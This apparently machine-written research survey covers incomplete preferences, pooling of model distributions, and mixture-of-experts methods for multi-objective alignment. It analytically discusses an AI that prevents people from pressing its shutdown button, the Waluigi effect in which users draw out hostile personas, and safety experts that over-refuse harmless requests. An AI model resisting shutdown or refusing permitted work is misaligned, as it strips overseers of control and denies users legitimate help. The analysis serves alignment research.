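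Sami Petersen turned the idea into a theorem in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has the agent compare whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks any that no other such plan strictly beat earlier. Petersen proves that if an agent with gaps in its preferences follows this rule, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, as judged by those preferences. The proof covers uncertain outcomes, even when the agent's later plans affect how likely an earlier event was. The rule also gives the agent a form of dynamic consistency, because a plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable later.

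On the evenings with one offer, this rule leads to much the same behaviour as the contract. If plans may include a random draw, refusing every trade is no longer acceptable, because the randomised plan is better by both sets of utilities. Both sides therefore agree that an agent shouldn't stick with mushroom, but they disagree about whether an agent that follows the randomised plan still has gaps.

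In the discussion below Petersen's article, Wentworth thinks that for practical purposes the gaps in the agent's preferences close at the first step, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that choosing one option doesn't show that the agent prefers it. An agent that picks anchovy pizza today might pick pepperoni if it faced the same choice again. If it were indifferent between the two, it would always choose a slightly better anchovy pizza over the pepperoni, but an agent with a gap could still choose the pepperoni.

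Petersen also asks whether gaps close as an agent makes more choices. They don't close if no new options appear. If options appear that the agent hadn't foreseen, some gaps may close in practice, but only up to a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. Then the agent always has at least as many options left to choose among freely as there are groups. The three toppings form two groups, with mushroom and pepperoni in one and anchovy in the other, so the choice between pepperoni and anchovy stays open.

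The dispute matters because Thornley wants to use preference gaps to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. An agent with no preference about when it is shut down would have no reason to spend resources on hastening or delaying it. Wentworth fears that such an agent would settle on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then prevent people from pressing it. Petersen agrees that his rule alone doesn't exclude this, and relies on further requirements in Thornley's proposal. His theorems refute the claim that an agent with gaps must follow dominated strategies, but they don't show that every such agent will be easy to shut down.

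### Being describable as a committee

An agent can fit the description of a committee without containing separate members. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues (2025) trained single agents, each with one reward, to have gaps in their preferences. Each agent plays a series of short episodes and can affect how long each one lasts. The experimenters reduce the reward for lengths the agent keeps choosing and prevent it from telling the episodes in a series apart. Its best policy is then to pick a length at random and collect as much as possible within it. By the paper's behavioural definition, such an agent lacks a preference between episodes of different lengths but has preferences between episodes of the same length.

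Gaps can also have ordinary causes. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists unclear options, too little time or too much computation required, and an incomplete list of the options. An agent with gaps like these might close them by thinking longer, whereas the household robot's two modules would remain opposed however long they had.

Conversely, an agent built from parts doesn't have to behave like a unanimous committee. For example, the robot that adds its two modules' Q-values ranks every action. Petersen similarly distinguishes a group agent made of subagents from a single agent whose preference relation has gaps.

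An observer also cannot infer the members from the behaviour. Wentworth's pizza agent could consist of one member who cares only about pepperoni and one who cares only about mushrooms, or of two members who like both toppings but disagree about which is better. Both committees accept and refuse exactly the same trades. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) needs, in general, an uncountable family of utility functions to represent an agent with gaps in its preferences. Nobody could build a committee that large, so in that case the members can only be mathematical constructs.

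A more serious worry is that the description may fit almost anything. Utility functions already have this problem. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) notes that even a robot that only ever twitches maximises some utility function. A committee description fits still more agents because it allows gaps in preferences. It does rule out cyclic preferences, which restricts what it can fit as long as someone has fixed what counts as the same option.

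Wentworth's treatment of path dependence loosens that condition. He imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, and Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. He makes these preferences consistent by splitting New York into two states, according to where the traveller came from. If states can be split this way without limit, no agent ever returns to an earlier state, so some committee fits any behaviour, even that of the robot that changes its mind every minute. Describing an agent as a committee is therefore informative only if someone decides beforehand which parts of the past can be used to split states.

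The committee description is more informative when somebody actually built the agent with vetoes. The designer knows the members, can examine each one's ranking, and can forecast that the agent will never make a change that any member ranks as worse. That forecast holds for untested combinations of circumstances, provided that the members rank the options correctly and the veto works.

### Forecasting an agent with a past

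To forecast what a unanimous committee will do, an observer needs to know the members' rankings, the available options, and what the committee has now, which depends on the order of earlier offers. If the members have signed a contract, the observer needs to know the result of its random draw, but after that a single ranking is enough. Filling the gaps in the committee's preferences therefore makes the agent easier to forecast, even if it removes a property that Thornley wants for safety.

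An agent that follows the Caprice Rule is harder to predict, because the observer needs a record of everything it has turned down. Even with that record, the observer can't predict some of its choices. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water, with each five metres away in a different direction. Nobody can predict which it will choose, but its destination is clear once it starts walking.

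Ordinary preference tests can miss these gaps in an agent's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data used to align AI systems with human values, because people generally have to pick one of two answers and can't call them incomparable. A fully rational person can then look irrational. Someone who tests an agent with such gaps in the same way may record pepperoni over anchovy on one day and the reverse on the next, and attribute the difference to noise. A better test would repeat the choice from different starting points and with one option slightly improved. Even with a full table of both modules' values, the owner of the robot with two vetoes can't predict whether it will vacuum tonight without knowing what it was doing when the sleeper went to bed.

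## Pooling the parts' probability distributions

The household robot with two vetoes keeps doing what it was already doing because its modules can only accept or refuse a change. If each module instead gives a probability for every action, a rule can merge these into one distribution. Language models and many robot controllers already work with probabilities, so designers can combine them this way without retraining.

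Say the cleaning module, acting alone, would vacuum with probability 0.6, wait with 0.1 and sweep with 0.3. The keep-quiet module would vacuum with 0.1, wait with 0.6 and sweep with 0.3. A linear pool averages the probabilities, and a logarithmic pool multiplies them:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o) = \sum_i \beta_i P_i(o), \qquad P_{\text{log}}(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

Here $P_i(o)$ is the probability that part $i$ gives to outcome $o$, the weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1, and $Z$ rescales the products so that they also add up to 1. With equal weights, the two pools are:

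| Action | Cleaning module | Keep-quiet module | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Sweep | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The linear pool gives the same probabilities as tossing a coin to decide which module picks the action, so the robot sweeps no more often than either module would alone. Before rescaling, the logarithmic pool gives vacuuming $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 0.24$ and sweeping $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.3} = 0.3$, so sweeping becomes the robot's most probable action even though it is not the most probable action for either module.

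A logarithmic pool also gives each part something close to a veto. If the keep-quiet module's probability for vacuuming drops from 0.1 to 0.001 and the difference goes to waiting, the agent still vacuums 30% of the time under the linear pool, but only 4% of the time under the logarithmic pool. If any part gives an action zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) derives both pools from the KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The logarithmic pool minimises the weighted total of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_i)$, which is large when the whole often does something that part $i$ would almost never do. The linear pool minimises the weighted total of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i\,\|\,P)$, which is large when the whole almost never does something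 that part $i$ would often do.

Logarithmic pooling is closely related to adding Q-values. If each part picks actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$, the pool's probabilities are proportional to $e$ raised to the weighted sum of the parts' Q-values. Logarithmic pooling therefore has the same problem with scales. If a programmer doubles the cleaning module's Q-values, the pool vacuums 44% of the time and sweeps 38%. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) describes this problem in text generation. When a designer combines separately trained reward models, the one whose scores vary most dominates, whatever its weight.

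### When every part gains by joining

Lee and colleagues ask when pooling would make the parts themselves better off. They draw on active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it favours and acts to bring them about. On this view, a part's probabilities express its preferences, and they define its welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They choose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text.

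If $w_i(o) = \log P_i(o)$ is this welfare and $P$ is the whole's distribution, a part gains by joining when its welfare gap is positive:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_o P(o)\,w_i(o) - \sum_o P_i(o)\,w_i(o).$$

The first term is the part's average welfare when the whole acts, and the second is its average welfare when it acts alone. For the robot's cleaning module, the first term is

$$0.31 \log 0.6 + 0.31 \log 0.1 + 0.38 \log 0.3 \approx -1.33,$$

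and the second is about −0.90. The gap is −0.43, and by symmetry it is the same for the keep-quiet module. By this measure, both modules lose from a pool that favours their obvious compromise. The linear pool is slightly worse for them, at −0.45 each.

With only two outcomes, the parts can never all gain, because the pool's probability for an outcome always lies between theirs. If one part would sweep with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.7, their equally weighted pool gives sweeping a probability of 0.82. The second part gains 0.10, but the first loses 0.17. If the two parts favour different outcomes, the pool gives each part's favourite a lower probability than that part does, so both lose.

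More outcomes don't help a linear pool. Lee and colleagues show this by rewriting the gap as

$$\Delta_i = H(P_i) - H(P) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_i),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how random a distribution is. The last term is never a gain, so a part can gain only if the whole is less random than the part. But the average of several different distributions is always more random than those distributions are on average. At least one part must therefore lose.

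A logarithmic pool with three or more outcomes can be less random than every one of its parts. In this version of Lee and colleagues' construction, both modules nearly always sweep, but each makes an exception about one time in ten:

| Action | Cleaning module | Keep-quiet module | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 |
| Vacuum | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Wait | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 |

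Each module almost rules out the other's exception, so the combined agent sweeps more reliably than either module would alone, and both gain about 0.13. Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist for any number of parts and any weights that don't give everything to one part.

The parts can't all gain if each is almost certain of a different outcome, and a part that gains may itself be a pool of smaller parts, some of which lose. Lee and colleagues also show how to split any agent that gives every outcome some probability into any number of distinct parts whose logarithmic pool is exactly that agent. As with unanimous committees, one can't tell which parts the agent has by watching the whole.

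### Is log-probability what a part wants?

The theorems are only as informative as their measure of welfare, and there are good reasons to doubt that measure. By this measure, the cleaning module's own probabilities don't maximize its welfare. Its average welfare is −0.90 when it follows them, but would be −0.51 if it always vacuumed. It would also gain 0.21 from an equal pool with a more decisive copy of itself, whose probabilities are the cubes of its own, rescaled to sum to 1. The copy has the same objective, so the gain can't come from cooperation between objectives.

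Counting decisiveness as a gain seems reasonable if a part's randomness is just noise, but sometimes the randomness matters. A part that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability gives all three the same log-probability, so by this measure it loses nothing if the whole always plays rock.

Some designers also reward a part for staying random. If $P_i$ is the best policy for such a part in a single choice, then the part's full objective, apart from its scale and a constant, is

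$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i] + H(P) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_i).$$

This is zero when the whole acts exactly as the part would and negative otherwise, so no part can gain from pooling, however many outcomes there are. The positive result therefore depends on treating a part's randomness as undesirable to that part.

Fine-tuned models raise another difficulty. Developers usually tune a model to earn a reward while penalising it for straying from a reference model, which is typically the model before tuning. *DeRaDiff* (2026) gives the formula for the ideal result:

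$$p(o) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(o)\, e^{r(o)/\tau},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Rearranging gives $r(o) = \tau \log\big(p(o)/p_{\text{ref}}(o)\big)$ plus a constant. The reward shows up in how much tuning raised or lowered a probability, whereas the probability itself mostly reflects the reference model. A model tuned for politeness gives a high probability to the word "the", but so did the model it started from.

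### Strengthening one persona and its opposite

Lee and colleagues also apply logarithmic pools to the Waluigi effect, in which, for example, training a language model to be helpful can make it easier for a user to draw out hostile behaviour. They treat the model as a pool of personas and ask what happens when the weight of a benevolent persona rises by $\delta$.

Let $v_i$ be persona $i$'s log-probabilities, shifted so that they average zero under the whole. For small changes in the weights, the whole's log-probabilities change by approximately

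$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i \Delta\beta_i\, v_i.$$

The benevolent persona contributes $\delta v_H$ to this sum. For the whole to stay almost where it was, something must cancel that contribution. Unless personas that resemble the benevolent one lose weight, personas that oppose it must gain weight.

For example, a pool might contain three personas: one that is benevolent, one that is its exact opposite, with $v_W = -v_H$, and one that gives every outcome the same probability. Moving 0.2 of the weight from the third persona to the other two, 0.1 to each, doesn't change the whole's behaviour.

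The argument assumes that training changes only the personas' weights, not the personas themselves, and that the changes are small. It depends most on the assumption that the whole barely changes. But a developer who trains a model to be helpful wants its behaviour to change, and if the whole can change as much as the extra weight would change it, no opposed persona has to gain weight. As Lee and colleagues point out, fine-tuning often includes a penalty for straying from the original model, but training could satisfy that penalty by strengthening the benevolent persona less.

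They also make a mistake in the special case they highlight, where only one persona is opposed and none of the others loses weight. Since the weights must add up to 1, the opposed persona has to lose whatever the others gain, so its weight can't rise. Their general inequality avoids this problem because it allows a neutral persona to lose weight, as in the example above.

Lee and colleagues use the same model to argue that developers should deliberately bring out the opposed persona and then suppress it. For the same permitted change in the whole, this can reduce the probability of bad outcomes by more than strengthening the benevolent persona would, because training can then push in a direction that was not available before. Their comparison does not account for the initial step of bringing out the persona. They describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline rather than an account of the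 mechanism in any particular model, and they report no experiments on the remedy.

### Combining language models while they write

Multi-objective decoding chooses each token by the weighted scores of separately tuned copies of a model, as in the methods that Xie and colleagues describe. If the scores are log-probabilities, this is a logarithmic pool. The formula for an ideally tuned model gives a good reason to combine models this way. With weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1,

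$$\prod_i p_i(o)^{\lambda_i} \propto p_{\text{ref}}(o)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i \lambda_i r_i(o)\Big).$$

The right side is the model a developer would get by tuning on the weighted sum of the rewards. So combining the behaviours here gives the same result as combining the goals, unlike with the rat's paths to the cheese. This holds if all the copies started from the same reference model, had the same penalty and reached their optimum, and if the pooled distributions are over complete texts.

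Pooling one token at a time breaks the last condition. For example, two models might each choose between opening words A and B with equal probability. After A, one model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After B, both models give 0.9 and 0.1. Pooling word by word with equal weights picks each opening half the time, because it doesn't account for disagreement about later words. Pooling complete texts with equal weights picks B 62.5% of the time, because B leads to texts to which both models assign high probability.

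*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a method that comes closer to pooling the models' distributions over complete texts. The method writes many partial texts in parallel, weights each one, and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the others. The models must share an alphabet, so the method works with bytes when their tokens differ.

Mixing tuned models doesn't necessarily give the best balance between objectives. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) compared multi-objective decoding, which mixes tuned models, with a method that leaves the language model unchanged and trains a value function for each objective. The language model, the small Gemma 2 2B, proposes 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each. The value functions predict how much reward each continuation will lead to,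 and the system keeps the one with the highest weighted total. On prompts that test both helpfulness and harmlessness, equally weighted value functions scored better on the worse-served objective than multi-objective decoding did. One possible reason, a weakness that Xie and colleagues mention, is that a mix of tuned models depends heavily on the quality of each model.

Each value function forecasts the reward assuming that the original model will write the rest of the answer. This assumption is wrong, because the system will keep choosing among continuations. But all the functions share it, so their sum at least describes a single future, unlike the sum of several egocentric parts' Q-values.

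Son and colleagues' method recalculates the weights for every block of text and shifts them towards whichever objective is doing worst. They had GPT-4o judge the answers against the original model's on both objectives and counted a win only if the lower of the two scores improved. Their method won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for fixed equal weights and 54.6% for a single model trained on both rewards. The lead over fixed weights is small enough that it could be chance. Scores on the worst-served objective fell with both shifting and fixed weights as the number of objectives rose to ten. The method takes about 3.3 seconds per 100 tokens, roughly ten times as long as writing one answer normally.

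Some evidence suggests that users can forecast the effect of changing the weights. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trained one model with a separate output head for each objective and combined the heads as the model generated text. Guiding the model towards particular objectives produced trade-offs that the paper calls smooth and predictable, and guidance on one objective sometimes improved related ones too. But these results concern scores over many answers. A user could know that more weight on safety will slightly lower the average helpfulness score and still not know which answers will change.

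### Composed robot policies

Many recent robot controllers are diffusion policies, which start from a random movement and remove the noise in small steps. At each step, a network estimates the direction in which the movement becomes more probable. This direction, called the score, is the gradient of the log-probability, so a weighted average of several policies' scores points towards movements that are likely under their logarithmic pool. This average equals the pool's own score only when the movements contain no noise, because adding noise to a pool gives a different distribution from pooling the noisy versions.

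Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, combined pretrained policies in this way. In a simulated task of placing an empty cup, a policy that used camera images succeeded 42% of the time and one that used three-dimensional point clouds succeeded 62% of the time. The combination succeeded 86% of the time with a weight of 0.4 on the camera policy. On a real robot, a combined policy placed bottles correctly in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 and 11 for its two parts.

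Combining policies did not always help. In a task with two shoes, the two policies succeeded 8% and 23% of the time on their own, and no mixture did better than 20%. In a hammering task, one policy always failed and the other succeeded 76% of the time, and giving the failing policy a weight of 0.1 cut the success rate to 61%. The best weight varied by task, even for the same two policies.

Cao and colleagues chose the weights by trying values in steps of 0.1 and keeping the best. They ran 100 trials per setting on this benchmark, so each success rate is uncertain by up to five percentage points, and picking the highest of several inflates the result somewhat. This may explain part of the average gains of 5 to 7 points on the benchmark, but not the 24-point gain in the cup task, where several neighbouring weights did about as well.

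These policies differ in their inputs or architecture, but all attempt the same task. The experiments therefore show that pooling can cancel out the parts' errors, but they don't test what happens when the parts have different objectives. Other work on composed robot policies has a similar limitation. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) lists systems that combine policies trained on different data sources, kinds of input, modes of behaviour or basic motion skills. Only the motion skills come close to separate objectives. Outside robotics, *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) combines diffusion models that were each tuned on a different reward, and lets the user set the weights without retraining.

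Cao and colleagues also tried two other combination rules, a logical AND and a logical OR. The AND rule adjusts the weights at every step so that the movement stays equally probable under both policies. The OR rule samples from a mixture, as a linear pool does. For two policies that averaged 39% and 30% over four tasks, plain averaging of the scores reached 41%, the AND rule 65% and the OR rule 64%. The AND and OR results were also within two points of each other for the other two pairs of policies. When the parts share a task, it seems to matter little whether the rule favors movements that are probable under both parts or samples from either one.

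## Language-model experts trained separately for each objective

Pooling combines the parts' outputs, so every model has to run in full. Developers can also join separately trained experts inside a single network. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has two main blocks. An attention block moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token on its own. To join several experts, a developer keeps one set of attention blocks and places the experts' feed-forward blocks side by side. If $h$ is a layer's internal representation of a token, the joined layer computes

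$$y = \sum_i g_i(h)\,F_i(h),$$

where $F_i$ is expert $i$'s feed-forward block and $g_i(h)$ is the weight that the router gives it. The weights add up to 1, and many routers set all but the largest few to zero. The formula resembles a linear pool, but it averages internal signals, which later layers then transform. The results about pooled probabilities therefore don't carry over.

### The three stages of BAR

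Two earlier methods joined experts in this way during pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Branch-Train-MiX (BTX, 2024) trains complete copies of a model on different subjects, joins them with a router, and then trains them further together. FlexOlmo (2025) keeps the original model as one of the experts and freezes all the shared layers, so every new expert has to work with the same attention blocks.

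Morrison and colleagues extended the idea to the later phases of training, when a model learns to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests. Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), starts from a 7-billion-parameter model that can already hold a conversation.

In the first stage, each new expert trains alone beside a frozen copy of the original feed-forward blocks, called the anchor. The mathematics and code experts go through mid-training on a large amount of text from their domain, then supervised training on example answers, and finally reinforcement learning. The tool-use and safety experts go through only the supervised step. The shared layers stay frozen during mid-training. The layers that read and write tokens may change during supervised training, and every shared layer may change during reinforcement learning. Freezing all the shared layers throughout, as in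 FlexOlmo, didn't work here. With the token layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on function calls instead of 46.4, because it couldn't learn the new tokens that the format requires.

The second stage combines the anchor and the four new experts into one network and averages the shared layers that the separate runs changed. Only the mathematics and code runs changed the attention blocks, so the average keeps about a quarter of each run's change to those blocks. The third stage trains only the router, on 5% of the example answers in every domain.

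| Model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Mathematics expert with anchor | 42.5 | 55.8 | 22.1 | 19.8 | 75.4 |
| Code expert with anchor | 41.0 | 26.9 | 50.4 | 19.8 | 75.3 |
| Tool-use expert with anchor | 39.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 46.4 | 79.1 |
| Safety expert with anchor | 38.1 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 21.1 | 94.6 |
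| All five together | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

A forecast that the combined model would match its best component in each category would be within one point for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, but ten points too high for chat. The combined model is worse at conversation than the initial model, even though it retains that model's feed-forward blocks unchanged. Joining the experts can't explain most of this loss, since each expert had already lost between 6 and 11 points when it ran with only the anchor.

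BAR's combined model scored 49.1 averaged over seven categories. An ordinary model that Morrison and colleagues retrained on all the domains scored 47.8 when they repeated only the imitation and reinforcement phases, and 50.5 when they repeated mid-training as well. BAR comes close to the score from full retraining, and its developers can upgrade one expert at a time. When they replaced an older code expert with a better one, the code score rose by 16.5 points and no other category fell by more than half a point. But to score 49.1, BAR has to run all five feed-forward blocks in each layer for every token, whereas the retrained model has only one per layer.

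The overall score fell only slightly, to 48.2, when four of the five experts ran for each token, but scores dropped sharply with fewer than four. With two experts active per token, the five-expert network scored 23.4 on mathematics, although the mathematics expert and the anchor had scored 55.8 as a pair. The router probably didn't pick the right pair often enough, and its errors do little damage when nearly every expert is active. Averaging the shared layers can't be the main cause, since the same network scored 56.2 with all five active.

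### Side effects between experts

An expert's label describes its effects poorly, as the safety column shows. Training on mathematics or code raised the safety score from 51.3 to about 75. Much of this gain probably came from the general instruction data that Morrison and colleagues mixed into every expert's training. Before reinforcement learning, the mathematics expert scored 72.7 on safety with those data and 43.2 without them.

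A tool-use expert trained without the general data looked fairly safe, scoring 89.1 on HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests. But it may have failed to help with those requests because it had lost much of its ability to converse, not because they were harmful. Its chat score was 21.9, less than half the initial model's, and it scored only 62.8 on a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, where the initial model had scored 100.

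Morrison and colleagues find that category averages stay stable as they add experts, and conclude that the experts do not interfere with each other. But some individual benchmark scores fell. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the score dropped from 40.0 with the mathematics expert alone to 31.6 with all the experts. The mathematics average barely moved because scores on easier word problems rose. Adding the safety expert cut the score on harmless requests from 98.8 to 88.0. Elsewhere the paper lists scores of 33.4 and 90.8 on these two tests for what seems to be the same five-expert design, so differences of two or three points may be noise, but both drops are larger than that.

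The safety average has a similar problem. BAR scores 94.0, against 92.8 for the model retrained by repeating only the later phases. Morrison and colleagues attribute the gap to reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which they say eroded the retrained model's safety. But on harmless requests the retrained model scored 98.8 and BAR only 88.0, so part of BAR's safety gain came from refusing more requests, including harmless ones.

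### One expert each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

BAR's experts mostly cover different subjects, so a router can often choose between them by topic. But helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty can all apply to the same sentence. *H3Fusion* (Tekin, Ilhan et al., 2024) trained one copy of Llama 2 7B for each aim. The helpfulness copy learned from 20,000 general instructions, the harmlessness copy from safe answers to dangerous questions, and the honesty copy from questions that invite popular misconceptions. This training changed only the feed-forward blocks, so all three sets can share the same attention blocks without any averaging. A router then activates two of the three sets for each token.

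Tekin and colleagues trained the joined feed-forward layers a little further on a mixture of the three datasets. To discourage wrong choices by the router, they added a gating loss,

$$L_{\text{gate}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log q_j,$$

where $N$ is the number of layers and $q_j$ is the weight that the router in layer $j$ gives to the expert matching the prompt's dataset. A weight of 0.9 costs about 0.1, while a weight of 0.3 costs about 1.2. Another loss term limits the size of each expert's parameters, and works as a dial. Applying it to the harmlessness expert raised the helpfulness score by 4 points and the share of unsafe answers by 1.4.

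*Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) proposed a lighter design called TrinityX, which leaves Llama 2's parameters frozen and trains a small add-on module for each objective. TrinityX multiplies the router's probability for each module by a fixed weight for that objective, and extra loss terms are meant to keep the routing varied and steady. The term meant to encourage diversity seems to have the wrong sign, because adding the entropy $-\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$ of the router's probabilities $\pi_i$ to a loss pushes the router towards a single module.

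*When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) presents their next system, AlignX. It fine-tunes a copy of the model for each of three aims, then records how the parameters changed and what the copy's typical internal activity looks like. When a query arrives, the router ranks these three experts. The system then adjusts their weights based on how complex each expert's activity pattern is and how neatly it clusters. These are geometric measures, and neither directly measures the quality of an expert's answer.

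The TrinityX and AlignX papers both describe misrouting as a central failure of earlier systems. In one of their illustrations, a model gives confident, detailed advice without mentioning its limits or suggesting a professional. The AlignX paper uses the term "Axis Collapse" for the combination of misrouting and forgetting, in which training for one aim erases another. Both papers support their claims about misrouting with example answers and graphs of expert activity, but neither reports how often the router chose wrongly.

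It is also unclear whether choosing the "wrong" expert worsens the answers. With the gating loss, H3Fusion's router mostly used the matching experts for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, but for honesty prompts it used the helpfulness and harmlessness experts together. That version still scored 43.3 on honesty, slightly above the honesty expert's 41.1. Perhaps the further training had changed the experts so much that their labels no longer described them.

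### How an average can hide unsafe answers

All three systems use the same three benchmarks. Helpfulness is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o prefers to those of an older model. Harmlessness is the percentage that a moderation model flags as unsafe, so lower is better. Honesty is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. The overall score is

$$\frac{\text{helpfulness} + \text{honesty} - \text{unsafe answers}}{3}.$$

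The following results are all for Llama 2 7B, and the last column follows from the others.

| Model | Helpfulness | Unsafe answers | Honesty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3Fusion's helpfulness expert | 66.5 | 46.0 | 26.9 | 15.8 |
| H3Fusion's harmlessness expert | 59.9 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 19.6 |
| H3Fusion's honesty expert | 6.8 | 3.2 | 41.1 | 14.9 |
| One model trained on all three datasets | 72.0 | 31.6 | 42.8 | 27.7 |
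| H3Fusion | 80.0 | 28.8 | 41.7 | 31.0 |
| TrinityX | 96.8 | 30.0 | 98.7 | 55.1 |
| AlignX | 91.2 | 29.4 | 91.1 | 51.0 |

The helpfulness expert gives unsafe answers 46% of the time and the honesty expert 3.2% of the time, yet their overall scores are less than a point apart. Under the scoring formula, one more win on an unrelated question offsets one more unsafe answer, a weighting few people would choose. In TrinityX, adding the full fine-tuning stage raised the overall score from 48.4 to 55.1, while unsafe answers rose from 23.2% to 30.0%. TrinityX's honesty expert by itself gave unsafe answers only 2.1% of the time.

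The two later systems gain in helpfulness and honesty but are slightly less safe than H3Fusion. The AlignX paper's abstract reports 4.3% fewer safety violations and a 171.5% higher win rate, but those percentages match a comparison between the rows labelled "Base Model", not between the complete systems.

Even the gains are hard to interpret. The base Llama 2 7B model scores 13.8 for helpfulness in Tekin and colleagues' results and 36.8 in those for TrinityX, so the scores may not be comparable across the two. The settings listed for TrinityX also describe experts that take 500 word-frequency numbers as input, which is hard to reconcile with experts inside Llama 2, which represents each token with 4,096 numbers.

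Multiplying a model's truthfulness rate by its informativeness rate hides the conflict between them. Suppose half of a model's answers are true but uninformative, such as "I don't know", and the other half are informative but false. The product is 25%, although no answer is both truthful and informative.

### Requests in which two aims conflict

None of the three main benchmarks tests what happens when two aims conflict in one request, because each set of prompts counts towards only one aim. A model that refused every dangerous question would get a perfect harmlessness score, even if some of those questions had a safe and useful answer. The training and test prompts for each aim also come from the same source, so the router can do well by recognising the style of a dataset.

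If a worried parent asks how many of a certain tablet would be dangerous for a toddler, the helpfulness expert might give a number and the harmlessness expert might refuse. The response then depends heavily on how the router mixes the two, and high scores on three separate sets of prompts don't show what that mixture would be.

Among these studies, the closest to a test of two objectives together is HoneSet, a set of 930 queries about staying honest while being helpful. Kashyap and colleagues used it to test both TrinityX and AlignX. The Llama 2 version of AlignX scored 84.7 for helpfulness and 87.6 for honesty. These are again separate totals, so they don't show what share of answers were both helpful and honest, and the queries don't target conflicts with safety. BAR's safety tests check whether a model refuses harmless requests or complies with harmful ones, but these are also separate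 prompts.

Newer work does judge each answer on both aims. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked a judge model whether each answer to a harmful request was safe and, if so, how informative it was from 1 to 10. Each expert in their system, SafeMoE, learned only from unsafe answers in one category, such as cybercrime or privacy violations. The researchers then froze the experts and trained a router on 800 answers that were both safe and informative.

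The largest version of SafeMoE answered safely 90.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the original Mistral 7B, and its safe answers averaged 8.1 for informativeness. It did about as well in categories for which the router had no examples. When the experimenters trained the experts on a stock refusal instead, the combined model refused nearly everything and its informativeness fell to about 5. Anyone who tested SafeMoE's experts individually would forecast a dangerous model, because the safe behaviour comes from the router's training.

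*HiRoute* (2026) uses the same two-step judgement for a system that routes between learned prompts. With only a general safety prompt, the model tended to give generic refusals, while the routed version gave specific protective advice. Both studies address the conflict between safety and usefulness, but neither combines a safety expert with a usefulness expert. Little work has tested how separately trained helpfulness and harmlessness experts behave when they disagree about the same request.

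*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) measures the router's mistakes directly. A base model writes a reply, a router classifies it into one of six kinds of harm, and a module trained for that harm rewrites it. The router scored above 80% on F1, a measure that penalises missed cases and false alarms. Because the system sends a whole reply to a named module, a person can see which module the router chose. This is harder to see when a router mixes experts for every token in every layer. But the router picks only the most probable harm, so a reply that was both violent and prejudiced would go to one module, and the other fault might remain.

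### Routing, averaging and joint training

Averaging whole networks works only if their weights have stayed close together. Morrison and colleagues' averaged model scored 36.9 when the models it combined had skipped mid-training, but 6.5, barely functional, when they had gone through it. Mid-training can involve 50 billion tokens and moves the models' weights far apart, and the average of two good networks isn't necessarily a good network. BAR can average its attention blocks because they stay frozen through mid-training.

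Small changes can also do damage if they alter routing. If a router scores two experts at 1.01 and 1.00 and only the higher one runs, lowering the first score by 0.02 sends the token through different parameters. *When Model Merging Breaks Routing* reports that when developers average several complete mixture-of-experts models, including their routers, the merged router often fails to send tokens to suitable experts.

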